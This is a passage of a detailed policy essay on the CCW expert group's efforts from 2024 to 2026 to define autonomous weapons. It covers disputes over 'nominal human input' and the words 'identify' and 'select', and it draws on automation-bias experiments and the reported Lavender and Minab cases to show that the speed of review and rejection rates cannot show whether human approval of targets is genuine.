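A government might also have worried that the sentence could cover weapons with a human operator. Armies already use guns and missiles that propose a target and wait for consent. Under the July text, critics could have called any of these an autonomous weapon by arguing that the operator consented too quickly or with too little information. The government would have had to defend its crews' judgement just to show that the rules did not apply. In den Bosch's summary does not list this objection, although it notes that the meaning of "nominal human input" affected the scope of a possible instrument.

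The summary also does not name the states that objected. In *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, Varella (2024) reports that China, Russia, Türkiye and the United States regarded characterisation as essential to progress, and that India, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed central parts of the draft. Their recorded objections concerned other matters, such as the word "lethal" and a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable and explainable, so it would be a guess to say that any of them objected to "nominal".

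### How the sentence disappeared

The debate on the characterisation took up nearly three days of a five-day session. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists revised versions dated 27, 28 and 30 August. The first revision seems to have kept the nominal wording, because several delegations later asked to return to the 27 August text and complained that the latest one omitted "nominal human input". In den Bosch therefore dropped the phrase after the 27 August version and no later than the one he presented on the afternoon of Friday 30 August.

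That last version came from private consultations, and Stop Killer Robots says that only an hour of meeting time remained when delegations saw it. Panama and Costa Rica complained that they had been left out of the consultations. The ICRC regretted that most of the room had not seen "exactly how this sausage was made". Varella reports that Panama also objected that references to "nominal human input" and "human intervention" had been removed even though most of the room supported them, and said that the Chair could not "give preference to one very small group of states over the rest".

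Other delegations defended the new text as an attempt at compromise. In den Bosch explained the omission more mildly than Panama had. He said some delegations had observed that the group could discuss the notion elsewhere in the rolling text, and he acknowledged that not everyone agreed. This is the only reason on record, and it concerns where the phrase belonged, not whether token approval should take a weapon outside the characterisation.

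The two explanations are compatible. A few states may have wanted the phrase removed, and moving it may have been the least contentious way to describe their request. Because the group worked by consensus, such states had considerable leverage, however many others supported the sentence. Nominal input was not among the four issues that in den Bosch listed as still unresolved by the group: the point in a weapon's life cycle at which autonomy appears, the line between military and dual-use systems, the meaning of "lethal", and the need for a list of excluded weapons.

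### The draft of 26 November 2024

In den Bosch issued an updated rolling text on 8 November and another dated 26 November. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the latter among the papers for the March 2025 session. The sentence on nominal human input did not return. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* quotes the new characterisation, in which an autonomous weapon can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" with no human user intervening "in the execution of these tasks".

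The last phrase excluded designers and programmers, who do not intervene while the weapon carries out its tasks. The change from "operator" to "user" followed a suggestion that received considerable support in August, when delegations pointed out that an operator might be a machine.

The new wording weakened the case for including weapons that need only token human approval. Read literally, the characterisation again excluded the gun with the fire button, because engaging the target is one of the tasks and a person who presses a button to release each shot intervenes in carrying it out. A state could still argue in good faith that an empty gesture isn't an intervention, but an opponent could reply that the group had considered a sentence to this effect and removed it. The state's best answer would be that the sentence was removed, as in den Bosch recorded, because delegations wanted to discuss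 the point elsewhere.

Part of the July sentence reappeared in the section on rules, which now required "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and prohibited weapons that could not meet this standard. There, the standard applied only to weapons that the characterisation already covered. The draft also addressed automation bias alongside harmful bias in data. Article 36 thought this was a mistake, because automation bias creates a risk of "nominal human decision-making".

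Article 36 wrote that the new characterisation "broadly captures" the systems that states must regulate, and it did not ask for the July sentence to be restored. It thought the main gaps were in the rules, which did not clearly require users to understand a weapon and its likely effects, and did too little about weapons that target people. Requiring users to understand the weapon would help prevent token approval wherever the rules applied, since an operator who doesn't understand what triggers a weapon can hardly judge a particular strike.

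Article 36 raised the concern that the new characterisation, which described an autonomous weapon as "an integrated combination" of components, might suggest that all of them have to be in one physical unit. In practice, software at a headquarters may find a target while a drone many kilometres away strikes it. If a clerk between the two approves every recommendation without reading it, a government could argue both that the parts are not integrated and that a human has intervened. The July sentence would have ruled out the second argument, but only if states could agree that the clerk's input was nominal.

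The November wording also added identification, which was not in the July characterisation. In August, states had asked whether to add identification to selection and engagement, and whether a weapon had to perform every listed function to count as an autonomous weapon. The phrase "identify and/or select" left this unresolved, and in 2025 the word "identify" became the main point of dispute.

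## What experiments and wartime reports show about human approval of machine-chosen targets

One complaint about the July 2024 sentence was that people could read "nominal human input" in different ways. Experiments and the wars in Gaza and Iran provide some evidence on whether an observer could recognise such input in practice. This evidence suggests that token approval happens and that good records can sometimes reveal it. But the two easiest things for an inspector to measure, how long operators look at each target and how many targets they reject, are poor guides to whether approval is token.

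### Automation bias

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) explain in *What is Human in Judgment?* that automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, leads to two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled an armoured vehicle. An operator makes an error of omission by failing to act because the software gave no warning.

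Time pressure, a heavy workload and opaque output make both errors more likely, and an operator with no independent information cannot catch the machine's mistakes.

Accurate software can also make human checking worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. After two hundred correct labels, an operator has little reason to study the next one. Explanations don't reliably help, because simplistic or demanding ones can increase misplaced trust. The designs that work best make people verify the output for themselves.

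People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgement. Air defence has examples of both. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under extreme stress. Disagreeing with the machine is therefore not necessarily a sign of good judgement.

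### Experiments on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with some features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice that was said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

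Participants with the least background in AI switched after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among those with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. People seem to become more trusting of AI when they learn a little about it, but warier when they know a lot. Participants also switched more in the harder rounds. These rates measure the influence of the advice rather than error, because switching was sometimes right.

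In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured error only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials and the civilians in 9.0%, counting trials in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

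This is encouraging for armies, though it isn't clear what caused the gap. The cadets had more education in AI, but they were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice answers right, while the civilians got 52%, hardly better than guessing between two options. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, and they think training is a likely explanation but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is sensible if the description of the testing is accurate. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to them.

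Kahn and colleagues probably overstate distrust when they report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, a figure that would make distrust far more common than undue trust. They counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and the number of trials roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include people who were right the first time, received matching advice from the AI and kept their answer. The researchers also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the machine.

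A larger problem in applying these results to weapons is that participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas someone approving a machine's target usually starts from the machine's answer. Half of the advice was also wrong. Armies are unlikely to field software that inaccurate, and the 2016 review suggests that people check reliable software less. Both differences probably make automation bias more likely in real approvals than in the test. As a safeguard, armies could copy the test's order and make operators record their own classification before they see the software's.

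### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known wartime reports concern software that recommends targets, not weapons that strike them. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* states that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza and that intelligence officers signed off on the strikes. The reports are still relevant to the problem of the fire button because the person's task, approving a target that a machine chose, is much the same.

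In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduced, a source said that humans often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source said that officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the person was male. The army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked that person. Another source, quoted in Common Dreams as "B.", said that verification took "just a few seconds". According to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, the +972 report also described internal checks which found that at least 10% of the targets had no apparent connection with Hamas.

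The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law, according to The Conversation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the IDF also described the software as an intelligence management tool that only outputs correlations in the data. RUSI suggests that if the reviews were as hurried as the sources said, the likely reasons were a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue.

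Both accounts could be accurate, since the IDF stated what analysts must do and Abraham's sources described what some of them did. But the sources are anonymous, and their accounts can't show how common the practice was. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues say that the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

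If so, the main human decision was how high a score had to be. That decision is important, and somebody should answer for it, but it concerns a class of people, and a commander who accepts everyone above a certain score has not considered any of them individually. Whether anyone else did would depend on what the analysts examined afterwards.

### Maven and the school in Minab

American forces used the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir, in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and helps staff choose and rank targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how computer-vision models label possible targets in live video and how people can validate the labels. CSIS thinks the system can speed up targeting without making the analysis less rigorous.

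On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that the military's database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

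The officials said that staff had used Maven to do in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. They also said that some personnel relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. That would be an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure. By Palantir's account, the software was not responsible for flagging such problems.

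Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon declined to comment, citing the investigation. According to *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had said in March that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told reporters that AI does the initial screening so that analysts can concentrate on verification, according to Jewish World Review. Software that sorts the data could in principle give people more time to check each target, if commanders use the time for checking and not for more targets. Defense One (2026), however, concluded that Maven lets the process move faster than people can validate it.

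*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a rival account in which AI hardly matters. Former officials said that the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but if they had outdated information and didn't compare old and new satellite images, they would have had little reason to doubt that it was a military site. Albergotti adds that software might well have caught the mistake, and that even an internet search could have.

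The accounts differ on how much Maven contributed but agree that people misclassified the site and that the review did not correct the error. Minab is therefore weak evidence about token approval of a machine's choice. People had put the site in the database and assigned the location that the Tomahawks hit, so on the usual definitions a human selected the target. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the inquiry found that those involved had been highly confident in the classification, which suggests that they were sincere but badly informed. A person who determines exactly what a weapon hits can still fail in the legal duty to verify the target. UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify this one and that the failure went beyond negligence.

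The strike is much better evidence about what a review needs. If reviewers had a day or more, as Albergotti's sources suggest, they had enough time but no information that could have contradicted the database. A specialist in preventing civilian harm might have supplied it, but Central Command had cut its team of these specialists from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature has caught some anomalies. It may also encourage staff to assume that a target without a flag is safe to approve.

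### What review times and rejection rates can prove

Reports of rapid approval usually give a number of seconds or a number of targets, but these figures leave out a lot. Suppose that software proposes 200 targets an hour, divided equally among ten reviewers. Each reviewer has an average of three minutes per target. If a proper check takes six minutes, the team can check only 100 of the 200. The other 100 have to wait or be approved unexamined, unless the army doubles the number of reviewers.

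The same arithmetic shows that strike rates alone are weak evidence of how long people spend reviewing each target. After three weeks, the American campaign in Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). At 400 a day, a single review desk staffed around the clock would have 216 seconds for each target, while ten desks sharing the work would have 36 minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small". He may be right, but calculating that time from the strike rate would also require the number of reviewers and the number of proposals they rejected.

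Suppose that 20 of the 200 proposals are wrong, meaning that the software has misidentified the object. The table compares three imaginary teams that all spend an average of 180 seconds per target. The first checks half of the targets for six minutes each, finds every error in that half and approves the rest without looking at them. The second spends three minutes on every target but checks something irrelevant, so its rejections are effectively random. The third has better software, which makes only two errors in 200 proposals, and images clear enough to check properly in three minutes.

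| Team | Wrong proposals | Proposals rejected | Wrong proposals caught | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks half the targets properly | 20 | 10 (5%) | 10 | 10 |
| Checks something irrelevant | 20 | 10 (5%) | 1 | 19 |
| Checks all targets, with better software | 2 | 2 (1%) | 2 | 0 |

Average time doesn't distinguish these teams. The rejection rate is misleading here, because the team that approves no wrong targets has the lowest rate, and the two teams with equal rates differ greatly in how many errors they catch. If a commander set a minimum rejection rate to prove that reviews were genuine, a team could meet it by rejecting every twentieth target.

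It is more useful to compare how often reviewers reject wrong targets with how often they reject right ones. The team that checks half the targets rejects 50% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. The team with the irrelevant check rejects 5% of each, so it does no better than rejecting targets at random. Equal rejection rates are about the closest thing to a numerical sign of nominal approval. Kahn and colleagues recorded the data needed for this comparison in their experiment, namely whether people followed or rejected advice and whether the advice was right or wrong, although an army would need to count agreement with the machine separately from rejection of it.

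The check that Abraham's sources described in Gaza resembles the irrelevant check. Confirming that a target is male would screen out any women Lavender had marked, but it would not separate militants from male civilians. If the sources are right, that limitation is stronger evidence of nominal approval than the 20 seconds. A 20-second approval may be harmless if another analyst has already spent an hour on the file and the officer is only confirming that nothing has changed.

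This measure requires knowing which targets were wrong. In training, instructors can insert false targets and count how many the reviewers catch, though reviewers who expect a test may be more careful than usual. In war, an army may learn which targets were wrong only after the strike, if at all. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Without such checks, an army could not tell which of the three imaginary teams its own reviewers resembled.

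When the truth about a target is unknown, other records can help show whether the human review was substantive. Computer logs might record whether the reviewer opened the original image or only the summary, whether the reviewer had a source from outside the same database, and whether the reviewer entered a classification before seeing the machine's. These records don't prove that the reviewer thought about the target, since people can open a file without reading it. But if a reviewer approved a hundred targets in a row without opening any images and had no other source, it would be hard to call those approvals substantive.

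All of these measures describe one team under one workload, and the same crew might pass with ten prompts an hour and fail with a hundred. These measures therefore suit a rule on use better than a definition of autonomous weapons, since a rule can limit the number of prompts per reviewer or require tests with false targets.

Outsiders would also need access to the records. The Minab investigators examined databases, satellite images, targeting records, communications and computer logs, according to The Free Press Journal, so their report could show what the reviewers looked at. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November 2026. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to submit the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, according to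 The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In October, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

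## 2025: whether describing a target is the same as choosing it

The Geneva group next met on 3 March 2025 to discuss the November 2024 wording under which an autonomous weapon can "identify and/or select, and engage a target". The Congressional Research Service (2025) had described this wording as a provisional consensus a week earlier, but by lunchtime on the day of the meeting it was clear that there was no consensus.

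Ireland spoke first and wanted the text to mention nominal human input again. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025), a machine-made transcript of the morning session, Ireland warned that states could take "intervention by a human user" to include minimal or cursory involvement. It suggested putting "meaningful" before "intervention". Austria, Chile, El Salvador and Uruguay supported this or a similar change. According to the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), also a machine-made transcript, the United States replied in the afternoon that each country would then decide for itself what was meaningful, and it would be unclear which weapons the text covered. Delegations had made a similar complaint about "nominal" in August. When in den Bosch summed up the day, he named the word "lethal" and the list of functions as the two main issues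 and did not include the Irish proposal.

The word "identify" in the list of functions caused trouble. In one ordinary sense, a person who writes a target profile has identified the weapon's targets. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it identifies, selects and engages targets by itself, a government could say that people did the identifying, and the rules would not cover the weapon. Brazil feared that even "perfunctory" human involvement in identification would then be enough to exclude a weapon from the definition, and said this would exclude almost all existing loitering weapons.

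Britain came close to making such an argument in 2018. Sari recounts that Britain suggested to the group that systems like Phalanx can detect a target using parameters that a controller has specified, but cannot both detect and select one by their own reasoning. On this view, a gun that finds and shoots down missiles with no help from its operator does not select its targets, because people set the criteria.

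### What delegations meant by "identify"

The ICRC explained that afternoon that it used "identify" to mean determining "a general target profile or a list of potential targets" for the system, and "select" to mean matching a specific person or object against that profile or list. The people who assemble the Harpy's library of radar signals have therefore identified its targets, and the Harpy selects one when it matches a particular radar to the library. The ICRC wanted the definition to cover such a weapon even though people had identified its targets, because it was concerned with whether a human had selected the specific target.

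The United States used "identify" for something the machine does. It argued that a system has to perceive an object as a possible target before selecting it, and locate the object before directing force at it, so selecting and engaging both depend on identifying. In this sense, writing a loitering munition's target profile in advance doesn't count as identifying, because it doesn't involve perceiving an object. The United States could therefore insist on all three functions without opening Brazil's loophole. But "identify" would add very little to the definition, because any weapon that selected and engaged targets by itself would also have to identify them.

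American usage was not consistent, however. *Agenda item 5(b)* (September 2020), a United States statement to the group, describes a weapon that is semi-autonomous if its operator identifies a specific tank, but autonomous if the operator fires it to loiter over an area and select tanks itself. The Congressional Research Service likewise describes fire-and-forget missiles as striking "human-identified targets". In both cases, "identify" means picking out a particular object, which the ICRC calls selecting. Ukraine's technical expert wanted to reverse the order of the words because, in his view, a system selects an object before identifying it as friend or enemy.

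Some delegations wanted a cumulative list, in which a weapon has to perform every function. Austria and Brazil asked them to explain what they meant by "identify" and which weapons they hoped to exclude.

### "And", "or" and "and/or"

Israel gave the most concrete answer. It worried that the "and/or" wording would cover homing missiles, which people launch towards a specific target and which then pinpoint it by recognising a signal. These missiles identify and engage the target but do not choose it. Israel said that such munitions had existed for decades and "raise no real issue of autonomy". Singapore said that a weapon should not count as autonomous if, for example, an operator still has to select its target or check whether the target is friend or foe.

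The table applies four possible lists to some familiar weapons. The Harpy appears twice because its treatment depends on whether "identifying" means writing the profile or matching an object to it.

| Weapon | What the machine does | "Identify, select and engage" | "Identify, select or engage" | "Identify and/or select, and engage" | "Select and engage" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb guided to fixed coordinates | Engages | Outside | Covered | Outside | Outside |
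| Homing missile fired at a chosen target | Identifies, engages | Outside | Covered | Covered | Outside |
| Harpy, if writing the profile is identifying | Selects, engages | Outside | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Harpy, if matching the profile is identifying | Identifies, selects, engages | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Joining the functions with "or" makes the definition too broad, since read literally it would include software that only identifies targets and has no weapon attached. Yet the group had used "or" in 2019, when it agreed that autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" was an essential characteristic of these weapons. Japan and France cited the 2019 language in support of a cumulative list, which requires all the functions, but Sari points out that this language lists them as alternatives.

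With "and/or", a weapon has to engage targets and also identify them, select them, or both. The ICRC said it read the phrase as requiring selection and engagement, with only identification optional. That reading would have excluded homing missiles, but it is not what the words mean. The United States was right that "and/or" treats identifying and selecting as interchangeable.

Israel and the ICRC disagreed less than they appeared to. Both would have excluded from the definition a missile that homes on a target chosen by a person, and they could have done so by deleting "identify" and leaving "select and engage", as Austria mentioned in the afternoon. "Select and engage" was the only one of the four lists under which the Harpy was autonomous and the homing missile was not, whatever "identify" meant.

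Some supporters of a cumulative list wanted to exclude much more than homing missiles. India said a weapon was not autonomous if a human was in or on the loop for any of the three functions, which would exclude weapons an operator only supervises. China wanted the definition to cover only systems that perform all three functions in a closed loop and also improve themselves through learning. Israel proposed adding "independently" before "identify", so a state could argue that no weapon using a human-written profile meets the definition. Ireland objected that the group would end up describing only fully autonomous weapons, although the lower tier of rules was meant for weapons such as loitering munitions. Pakistan warned against regulating systems that might never exist while ignoring those that already do.

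Austria worried, as Article 36 had earlier, that a state could avoid the definition by splitting the functions between separate devices. In den Bosch answered that the text was meant to treat such devices as one system.

### Germany and the word "further"

The July 2024 draft referred to weapons that operate without "further" human intervention, but the November draft dropped the word. Germany wanted it restored, arguing that the characterisation would otherwise apply only to fully autonomous weapons, which would make two tiers of rules meaningless. France explained that "further" acknowledges that people have to be involved upstream before a system can operate by itself. Without it, a government could say that programming or launching the weapon was already an intervention. Finland, Italy, Bulgaria and the European Union also supported the word.

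Germany's statement described a lethal autonomous weapon as "completely removed from human control" and outside a responsible chain of command. No weapon that fitted this description could meet the conditions of the second tier, which requires a responsible chain of command.

Restoring "further" would have stopped anyone from counting a target profile as an intervention, since people supply the profile before activation. But under a cumulative list the weapon must also identify its targets, so a government could concede that nobody intervened after activation and still maintain that the weapon had not identified them.

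Pakistan thought that the existing phrase "in the execution of these tasks" already served the same purpose as "further". Russia considered that phrase superfluous. Several delegations wanted "once activated", which Russia also opposed because states would then have to agree on what activation is and who carries it out.

### From May to September

On 12 May, in den Bosch issued a draft without "identify", covering systems that "can select and engage a target". According to Sari, in den Bosch explained that a weapon typically has to identify a target before selecting it, so "select" includes identification. Many delegations at the September session liked this version because it left fewer loopholes. France, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, said that the characterisation "should remain wide reaching". Others replied that identification and selection are distinct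 phases of targeting, and that merging them could blur the boundary with weapons outside the group's mandate.

The United States submitted a working paper on autonomy, dated 2 September. In the passages that Sari quotes, it describes an autonomous weapon as one that can, after activation, "initiate and execute all actions necessary to engage the target" without any operator intervention. The paper also discusses missiles that lock on after launch. A crew generally fires such a missile expecting it to find the intended target, and the United States thought it made sense to exclude these missiles from the characterisation.

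This is a reasonable way to tell a choice from a description, but it depends on what the crew knew and expected, and an inspector cannot learn that from the missile. The American example of the tank-hunting weapon raises the same issue. The United States classifies that weapon by how a crew uses it, while the Geneva drafts covered any system that "can" perform the functions. Read literally, the drafts would cover a weapon that can loiter and select tanks even when a crew fires it at one particular tank. In March the United States had proposed the words "designed or used" to address this. Austria objected to "designed", because another of the treaty's protocols had shown that a state can always say it designed a weapon for something else.

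The ICRC then suggested restoring "identify" with a definition. The text that the group discussed on 5 September, which Sari reproduces, defined identification as searching the surroundings for possible targets and checking whether anyone or anything there fits a profile set in advance. In March the ICRC had described selecting in almost the same way. It presumably changed its usage because, if states insisted on the word "identify", the safest course was to define it as something only the machine could do.

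Under a second sentence in the September text, a weapon was not excluded from the definition just because a human operator "sets the target(s)" or the parameters of a profile. This went too far, because someone who picks out the tank beside the bridge has also set the target. The sentence therefore gave no weight to the kind of human input that should exclude a weapon.

In den Bosch acknowledged in a paper that same day that there were "multiple versions of identification". He distinguished identification during development, identification after activation in a broad sense, and the mere recognition of an intended target. Sari finds five meanings in the debate, and they have very different effects in a cumulative list. If identifying means detecting an object, or confirming that it is the intended target, a homing missile can do it, and only the word "select" excludes the missile from the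 definition. If it means matching an object to a profile, the Harpy does it. If it means constructing the profile before activation, no weapon does it, and the definition covers nothing. The definition would also cover almost nothing if identifying meant deciding that an object is a lawful target. Yet some delegations had this legal meaning in mind in March 2026, when they said that "identify" brought the text closer to the principle of distinction.

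### The draft of 18 December 2025

In den Bosch put "identify" back in December but left out the September definition. The characterisation in the GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December covered a combination of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The delegations that wanted a cumulative list had won on that point, and in return the other side got sub-paragraph A, under which a system is not excluded from the characterisation because an operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". The text included neither Germany's "further" nor Ireland's "meaningful".

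Sub-paragraph A closes the loophole that Brazil described, so a government can no longer exclude the Harpy from the characterisation just by pointing to the people who set its parameters. The sub-paragraph also implies that "identify" cannot mean writing a profile. If it did, every weapon with a human-written profile would already fail the test in the main paragraph, and sub-paragraph A would have no purpose. But this is only an inference, and a lawyer could answer that ruling out one reason for excluding a weapon does not mean the weapon is included.

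The draft's wording also left a small gap, because it mentioned only parameters set by an operator. Intelligence analysts and manufacturers may do most of the work on a signal library. It would be strange if their input counted for more than the operator's, since they are further from the attack, but the draft did not rule this out.

The word "parameters" is a bigger problem, because a person can keep adding parameters until only one object fits the description. An operator might tell a weapon to strike any frigate of a certain class, then only those in a particular strait, and then only the one with a certain hull number. The December draft had no provision for the point at which describing a target becomes choosing it.

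Describing a target amounts to choosing it if a person has a particular object in mind and can expect the weapon to strike that object, however many objects fit the description. An operator might tell a weapon to strike the strongest radar in an area. Only one radar fits, but the operator may not know which one it is or what stands next to it. A crew that has been watching a particular lorry on an empty road might give its missile only the description "lorry". Thousands of lorries fit, but the crew has chosen this one and has good reason to expect the missile to hit it.

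When the group met in March 2026, delegations criticised the draft from both directions. The objection that it covered fire-and-forget and homing missiles was weaker than it might seem. Sub-paragraph A does not by itself bring any weapon into the characterisation, and the main paragraph applies to a missile fired at a chosen target only if the missile still "selects". But the objection was fair in one respect, because the draft listed human input that leaves a weapon inside the characterisation and none that takes it outside. The group began to add a sentence on this during the session.

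Sari reports that other delegations objected to the cumulative list because a weapon that does not perform any one of the three functions falls outside the definition. If selecting a target means giving final approval, then a person who rubber-stamps the machine's proposals does the selecting, and the weapon is not covered. Sub-paragraph A does not change this, because someone who approves a target has not set its parameters. More than a year after the sentence on nominal input was removed, the gun with the fire button could still fall outside the definition.

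### Can "select" carry the definition?

Sari would delete "identify" again and give "select" a broad meaning that includes identification. He argues that the two functions overlap too much to assign one to people and the other to a machine. If the machine identifies and engages targets while people make all the choices, people have preselected its targets. If people do all the identifying, including confirming the particular object, and the machine only applies a rule for approving the strike, Sari says they have in effect preselected the targets as well. Both weapons belong outside the definition, so using "and/or" has no benefit.

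Sari's treatment of the second case is less convincing. People might confirm that twenty vehicles are lawful targets and leave the machine to decide which three to destroy. The machine then determines which crews are attacked, even though people have checked every vehicle. Sari would presumably treat all twenty as preselected. The ICRC's position in March 2025 suggests the opposite, because it regarded drawing up a list of potential targets as identification, with selection still done by the machine.

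The consequences of a narrow meaning of "select" strengthen the case for a broad one. In ordinary English, to select is to choose between options, and Additional Protocol I uses the word this way when it requires attackers who have a choice of objectives to select the one likely to endanger civilians least. A Harpy that finds a single radar and dives on it has compared the radar with its library but has not chosen between options, so under the December draft a government could say that the Harpy identifies and engages but never selects. Britain made a similar argument about Phalanx in 2018. If selecting includes searching and matching, governments cannot argue this.

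The broad meaning also applies to weapons that follow more complicated instructions. In the Lieber Institute article, Sari discusses the SPICE-250, a guided weapon made by the Israeli company Rafael. It learns the features of a type of target before the strike and matches them to images from its camera, and users can set a policy for engaging secondary targets. Writing such a policy is a real decision, but if the policy leaves the weapon to find whichever suitable object is available, the weapon still determines what it hits.

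A serious objection follows from Sari's own analysis. He concludes that selection is never fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, because people always carry out some of the stages of selecting a target. A government could therefore argue that no weapon selects targets without human intervention. The more stages "select" includes, the more human work a government could cite, so the loophole that Brazil found in "identify" could move to "select".

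Sari's best reply is that he does not rely on the verb alone, because he would also keep the sub-paragraph on human-set parameters in its later, fuller form. Human work on a category of targets would then not take a weapon outside the definition. Intervention would matter only while the system was carrying out its own part of the selection. If that part includes finding and settling on a particular object, the weapon selects, however much people did beforehand. He says the important question is which tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the machine.

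This reply works for the Harpy, though it makes the sub-paragraph more important than the choice of verbs. If the sub-paragraph were clear enough, "identify" could stay in the list with little harm. The reply is much weaker for token approval, which Sari also expects the broad meaning of "select" to resolve. An operator who accepts every target on the screen intervenes after activation, in the last stage of selection. Broadening "select" does not settle whether that intervention is too slight to count.

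## March to July 2026: a two-sentence test of who chose the target

Under sub-paragraph A of the December draft, a weapon was not excluded from the characterisation just because an operator had set "the parameters of the target(s)". When the Geneva group met again on 2 March 2026, delegations read these words in opposite ways. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning session, which is again machine-made, Norway thought that the characterisation still covered a weapon however much the operator had determined, from a general target profile up to specific targets. Israel objected that people also set target parameters, such as the GPS coordinates that guide a missile's flight, for weapons that clearly have nothing to do with autonomy. China suspected a contradiction. If setting the parameters counts as human intervention, the main paragraph excludes the weapon, but under sub-paragraph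 A setting them is not enough to exclude it.

South Korea asked whether setting parameters meant "setting the conditions or picking the targets". By June, the draft had one sentence on setting the conditions and another on picking the targets.

### India on nominal and substantive input

India told the March session that it saw value in distinguishing human input "that may be nominal from what would be substantive". It credited the ICRC with proposing sub-paragraph A, and Switzerland also thanked the ICRC for the drafting. But India thought the draft did not make the distinction clearly enough, since it could inadvertently cover fire-and-forget missiles.

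India then said that if a person's parameters amount to fixing a target, the weapon has no real autonomy, except perhaps in tracking, and should fall outside the definition. The definition should cover a weapon when the person supplies only conditions and the weapon determines whether an object it discovers meets them, because that weapon has real autonomy.

"Nominal" had changed its meaning since July 2024, when the Chair's sentence concerned input after activation. India was describing input before activation. Analysts might spend two years assembling a library of radar signals, while a crew might take ten seconds to pick out one lorry. In India's terms, the library is nominal input and the crew's choice is substantive, because only the choice determines which object the weapon will hit.

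Carelessness therefore doesn't affect the classification. A crew that picks the wrong lorry after ten hurried seconds has still made a substantive input, so its missile stays outside the characterisation. The mistake is a matter for the duty to verify targets, as in Minab.

A year earlier, India had argued that a weapon with a human in or on the loop falls outside the definition of autonomous weapons. It now accepted that a weapon could meet the definition even if people had written the conditions for identifying a target.

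### France's division of work

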